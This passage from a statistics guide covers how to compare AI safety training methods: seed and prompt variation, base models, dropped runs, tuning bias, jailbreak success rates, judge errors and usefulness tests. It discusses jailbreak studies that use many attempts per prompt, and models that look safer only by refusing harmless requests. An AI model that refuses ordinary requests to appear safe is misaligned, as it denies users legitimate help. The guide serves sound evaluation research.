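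The same mistake is widespread in brain imaging. In *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) reviewed 100 experiments and found 63 that should have allowed for variation between stimuli, such as words or faces. They knew of no study that had done so with the appropriate model. In their simulations with moderate variation between stimuli, allowing for it reduced the strength of the evidence (the estimate divided by its uncertainty) by 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. Adding participants therefore increased the overstatement, as adding seeds does in the table.

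Running one test across seeds and another across prompts does not solve the problem because, as Clark pointed out, both can be significant when the correct combined test is not. Clark's conservative approximation combines two t values as t₁t₂/√(t₁² + t₂²), so two values of 2.5, each significant alone with a reasonable sample, combine to only 1.8.

Treating the test items as fixed is sometimes reasonable. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (a post on the blog Psychological Statistics) gives three such cases: the researcher cares only about those items, the items are nearly identical to all the others, or a single item is enough to refute a claim that something always happens. For example, a company that must pass a fixed list of 100 tests can ask which method does better on that list. The report should then limit its claim to that list and not extend it to harmful requests in general. Kotawala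 notes that the gap between two finished models on the tested prompts is a fixed quantity and needs no hypothesis test unless the prompts represent a larger population.

To detect the problem, researchers can average each episode's gap over all the runs and check whether a few episodes produce most of the difference. The simplest remedy is to draw new episodes for every pair. The variation between episodes then becomes part of the spread between pairs, and the ordinary analysis is correct. In the example with 25 pairs, this also lowers the true standard error from 2.5 points to √(45.5/25) = 1.3, because the comparison covers 2,500 different episodes. If only one test set exists, the bootstrap has to redraw its prompts too, as explained earlier.

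### One base model for every pair

A shared base model causes the same difficulty. Suppose method B's advantage averages 4 points but varies between base models with a standard deviation of 3 points. A would then be safer on about 9% of base models. If every pair starts from one of those models, training more seeds will only make the researchers more certain that A is safer, even though B is safer on most base models.

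Nobody appears to have measured how much the gap between two safety methods varies between base models, so the 3 points are an assumption. But base models do have individual weaknesses. Chang and colleagues estimated how strong each attack template was against each model and how hard each request was to refuse, then removed both effects from the results. Results were more strongly correlated between models with the same base than between models from separate pretraining runs, and removing the two effects widened that difference from 0.210 to 0.525. A shared base therefore also passes on reactions to particular combinations of template and request. They also cite an experiment in which branches of one pretraining run, differing only in the last 1% of their text, still refused differently after identical further training.

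Researchers can check whether the advantage recurs by testing more than one pair from each of several base models. With five base models, the assumed variation contributes a standard error of 3/√5 = 1.3 points instead of 3. A researcher who can test only one base model should name it in the claim.

### Pairs that go missing

Some training runs crash or diverge, where the model's weights grow out of control and its behaviour collapses. A paired analysis needs both runs in a pair, so researchers may drop a failed run along with its partner. If the failed runs tend to be the unsafe ones, the remaining pairs give a biased estimate. Statisticians call such missing data *informative*.

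Suppose 80% of a new method's runs violate the safety constraint in 5% of episodes, and the other 20% diverge and violate it in 50%. The new method's average is 14%, which is worse than method A's 12%. If the researchers drop every pair with a diverged run, they will compare 5% with 12% and conclude that the new method is 7 percentage points safer. With five pairs, they would typically drop only one, which might seem too minor to mention.

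Some failures look purely technical but still depend on the method. For example, a method that trains more slowly will have more runs that reach a computing cluster's time limit. Patterson and colleagues note that animal researchers commonly exclude poor performers, a practice they adopted because scientists had identified genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement learning has no comparable justification for dropping outliers, so Patterson and colleagues advise caution.

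Single answers can go missing too. Chang and colleagues counted only coherent answers, and one model gave no coherent answer to one of their 3,212 jailbreak prompts. They left that prompt out of analyses that needed complete results, which can hardly have affected the findings. But excluding such prompts could hide a serious problem if one safety method often made a model incoherent.

A reader needs to know how many runs started and finished in each arm, and why the others stopped, to detect informative missing pairs. The researchers should decide before training how to score a failed run. They could, for instance, test its last saved model. If a machine fault stopped the run, they can repeat it with the same seed, as long as they follow the same rule in both arms. Medical researchers have a similar principle, *intention to treat*, under which they analyse every patient as part of the group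 to which that patient was first assigned.

If the missing results can't be recovered, researchers can still calculate the best and worst cases. In the example, the violation rate in the missing fifth of the runs could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the new method's average lies between 4% and 24%. That range includes method A's 12%, so the data do not show which method is safer.

### Seeds and matches chosen after the fact

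Researchers usually try several settings of a new method, such as different penalty weights, and keep the one that works best. If they then report that setting's results on the seeds they used to choose it, they overstate the method's safety, because the setting probably won partly by luck. Patterson and colleagues call this *maximization bias*.

Suppose researchers train ten settings of a new method on five seeds each, and every setting has the same true average as method A, 12%. An average of five runs has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the lowest of the ten averages will typically be about 8.6%. That setting would make the new method appear 3.4 points safer than A, even though they are equally safe. If all the settings and method A use the same five seeds, and any two results from the same seed have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces this false advantage to about 2.4 points.

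Patterson and colleagues warn against treating the seed as a setting to tune. They recommend choosing the settings on one group of seeds, then training the chosen version on new seeds and reporting only those results. This discards the tuning runs and may give a precise estimate for a setting that was not really the best. They also propose resampling the tuning runs many times and picking the setting with the best average each time, which takes less compute. This shows how much the choice depends on luck, but the reported averages come from the same runs that determined the choice, so lucky settings still have an advantage. New seeds are safer for claiming that one method beats another.

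A paired comparison can also mislead if one method is tuned more than the other. In one example from Patterson and colleagues, DQN looked much worse than a supposedly new algorithm on Lunar Lander, but only because DQN's settings came from another task. DQN improved greatly after retuning.

Choosing the pairs after seeing the results is just as harmful. In the five-pair pilot from the earlier sections, someone could match the safest run of A with the safest run of B, the second safest with the second safest, and so on:

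| | Original pairs | Pairs matched by result |
|---|---|---|
| Differences | −3, +5, +10, +3, +5 | +4, +5, +3, +3, +5 |
| Average difference | 4 points | 4 points |
| 95% interval | −1.8 to +9.8 | +2.8 to +5.2 |
| Paired t-test | p = 0.13 | p = 0.0009 |

Sorting the ten runs by result before pairing them leaves the average unchanged but creates a strong correlation that did not exist in the experiment. A pair is valid only if its members share something the researchers fixed before training, such as a checkpoint or a seed. An outsider can rarely detect this kind of pairing from the results alone. Publishing the list of pairs before training prevents it, and repeating the comparison with new seeds would expose it.

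### When two attack success rates are comparable

A safety comparison also depends on how researchers count failures. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and the test must measure those quantities accurately.

One study they examined violates the first condition. It reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack made 392 attempts at each prompt, and a scoring model picked the most promising answer, while the older attack produced one answer. If a prompt has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 attempts will succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave Llama 2 7B another study's plain harmful prompts 50 times each, with very random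 sampling and no attack. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the prompts, close to the 88% that the other study reported for the best of 17 attacks, though the judges were not identical.

The number of attempts per prompt can reverse a comparison of two safety methods. In an extreme case, model A always fails on 12% of prompts and never on the others, while model B has an 8% chance of failing on every prompt. With one answer per prompt, B is safer by 4 percentage points. With 50 answers, A still fails on 12% of the prompts, but B fails at least once on 98% of them. Giving both models the same number of attempts makes the comparison fair, but that number also has to match the threat the researchers have in mind.

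### A judge that makes the same mistakes in both arms

Most studies use an automatic judge to decide whether an answer is harmful. Its *true positive rate* is the share of real violations that it detects, and its *false positive rate* is the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly marks as violations. If the true violation rate is α, the measured rate is on average:

measured rate = true positive rate × α + false positive rate × (1 − α)

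Suppose the judge detects 70% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers in both arms of the running example:

1. Method A's measured rate is 0.70 × 12% + 0.05 × 88% = 12.8%.
2. Method B's is 0.70 × 8% + 0.05 × 92% = 10.2%.
3. The measured gap is 2.6 points instead of 4, because the judge's errors multiply the true gap by 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65.

If the judge makes the same mistakes on the same prompts in both arms, those mistakes add little noise to the paired difference, so the problem doesn't show up in the interval. The measured gap between the arms is also smaller and therefore harder to detect. With 100 episodes per run, the unpaired comparison would need about 40 runs per arm instead of 25.

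The same judge can have different error rates on the two arms of a comparison. Suppose a judge detects every blatant violation but no subtle ones. Method A has 8% blatant and 4% subtle violations, and a new method has 3% blatant and 11% subtle. The judge reports violation rates of 8% for A and 3% for the new method, so the new method looks 5 points safer, although its true rate is 14% and A's is 12%. The judge detects two thirds of A's violations but only about a fifth of the new method's.

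A paired comparison can mislead even when the judge's overall accuracy is the same for both systems. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both give harmful answers half the time, with a judge that is right about 80% of each system's answers. The measured rates of harmful answers are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. These figures imply that the judge detects 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its acceptable ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second system.

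According to Chouldechova and colleagues, another research group found that its judges often mistook one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. The prompts can also be at fault. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and only one of its ten prompts about political activities would clearly lead to a violation of OpenAI's policy if a model complied. A method that taught a model to refuse such requests would look safer without preventing any harm.

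People who don't know which arm an answer came from can check for judge errors by labelling a sample from each arm. Chang and colleagues did this because similar models might trigger the same judge errors, which would make their weaknesses look more alike than they are. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without seeing the judge's decisions. With the human labels, the correlation was 0.156 higher between models that shared a base than between models that did not. With the judge's labels, the difference was 0.203. The effect was real, but the judge's labels may have inflated it, though the human estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.036 to 0.294.

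Once researchers know the error rates in each arm, they can reverse the formula: α = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate). For method A, (12.8 − 5)/0.65 gives the correct 12%. But the error rates are also estimates. A random sample of 200 of A's answers would contain only about 24 violations, so the estimated detection rate would have a standard error of about 9 points. Researchers can reduce that uncertainty by labelling more violations, but not by training more seeds.

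### Luck that helps one method and hurts the other

Pairing assumes that a seed that is lucky for one method is lucky, or at least neutral, for the other, but it can be unlucky instead. If a seed leads to many crashes early in training, a method that learns from penalties might benefit from the extra examples, while a method that imitates safe episodes would have fewer to imitate. The correlation within pairs is then negative, as in the inventory simulations and Sakib's three pairs described earlier.

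The table shows the effect in the running example. The interval is for a paired t-test with five pairs, and the last column uses the power formula:

| Pair correlation | Variance of a difference | Half-width of the 95% interval | Pairs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 6.2 points | 13 |
| 0 | 50 | 8.8 points | 25 |
| −0.5 | 75 | 10.8 points | 37 |

The wide interval in the last row is correct. An unpaired test would narrow the half-width to about 7.3 points, but at a correlation of −0.5 it would produce false positives about 10% of the time instead of 5%. Shuffling the pairs does not fix this, because the two averages still depend on the same seeds. If earlier experiments suggest a negative correlation, researchers can use different seeds in the two arms, which brings the number needed back to about 25 runs per arm.

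Negative correlation is a much smaller risk when the pairs are prompts and failures are rare. Kotawala gives a formula for the lowest possible correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes. If two models have violation rates of 12% and 8%, the lowest possible correlation is −0.11, which occurs when they never fail on the same prompt. The variance of the difference between their rates is then only 11% higher than with no correlation. This limit doesn't apply when the pairs are whole runs and the outcome is each run's violation rate.

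### Opposite effects within an average

A correct average can still hide harm to part of the test. Suppose 80% of the episodes in the running example are plain harmful requests and 20% are jailbreaks:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 10% | 2.5% |
| Jailbreaks | 20% | 30% |
| Average | 12% | 8% |

Method B is safer on average only because the test contains few jailbreaks. If jailbreaks made up more than 43% of real requests, B would be the more dangerous method. Which method looks safer on average can also depend on the mix of models tested, as it did in David and Gervais's study of security agents.

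Researchers should therefore choose a few important groups of prompts in advance and report the gap between methods for each. To show that the effect differs between groups, they need to test the difference between the two gaps, here 7.5 − (−10) = 17.5 points. Finding that one gap is significant and the other is not isn't enough. Results from small groups are also noisy. With 20 jailbreak prompts per run, test noise alone gives a run's jailbreak rate a standard deviation of 9 or 10 points.

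A method can also lower the average violation rate while making the most severe violations more common. Suppose B reduces ordinary violations but doubles the rate of catastrophic ones from 0.05% to 0.1% of episodes. In 25 runs of 100 episodes per method, the expected number of catastrophic violations would be 1.25 for A and 2.5 for B. B would still have no more of them than A did about 35% of the time.

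A few severe failures therefore deserve individual attention, even when the averages favour the method that produced them. A test of 520 prompts that produces no harmful answers barely distinguishes a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. Kaur calculates that a single harmful answer in such a test is stronger evidence, favouring the higher rate by a factor of 1.5. For common harms, a test with no harmful answers is the stronger evidence.

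### A method that is safer because it does less

As the first section showed, a method can lower its violation rate by making a model less useful. Chouldechova and colleagues note that most jailbreaking studies still treat refusal as the same thing as safety. Counting only episodes where both agents finished the task does not solve this, because it brings back the problem of missing pairs.

Researchers often add a test of usefulness and report that it found no significant difference. With five runs per arm, that may mean only that the experiment was too small. A *non-inferiority test* instead requires positive evidence that the new method is not much less useful:

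1. Before training, choose a margin, the largest loss of usefulness that would be acceptable. This might be 5 percentage points in the share of harmless requests that the model answers well.
2. Calculate the 95% interval for the new method's usefulness minus the old method's, using the pairs if there are any.
3. Conclude that the new method is non-inferior only if the whole interval is above −5 points.

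| Difference in usefulness | 95% interval | Ordinary test | Non-inferiority test, margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 point | −4 to +2 | Not significant | Non-inferior |
| −1 point | −8 to +6 | Not significant | Inconclusive |
| −3 points | −4 to −2 | Significantly worse | Non-inferior |
| −8 points | −10 to −6 | Significantly worse | Worse by more than the margin |

The third row is not a contradiction. The new method is less useful, but by an amount that the researchers had decided to accept.

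The power formula still applies, with the distance between the true difference and the margin in place of δ. If the margin is 5 points, usefulness has a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, and the methods are equally useful, 80% power requires about 16 runs per arm. If the new method is actually 2 points less useful, the distance falls to 3 points and the number of runs per arm rises to 44.

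A claim that a method is safer without being much less useful has to pass two tests, one for safety and one for usefulness. Requiring both reduces power but does not increase the chance of a false positive, because the claim fails if either test does. Two independent tests with 80% power each will both succeed only 64% of the time, so each needs about 90% power for the pair to reach 80%.

The margin also needs a fixed reference point. If three successive methods are each 4 points less useful than the one before, each can pass a test with a 5-point margin, even though the third is 12 points less useful than the original.
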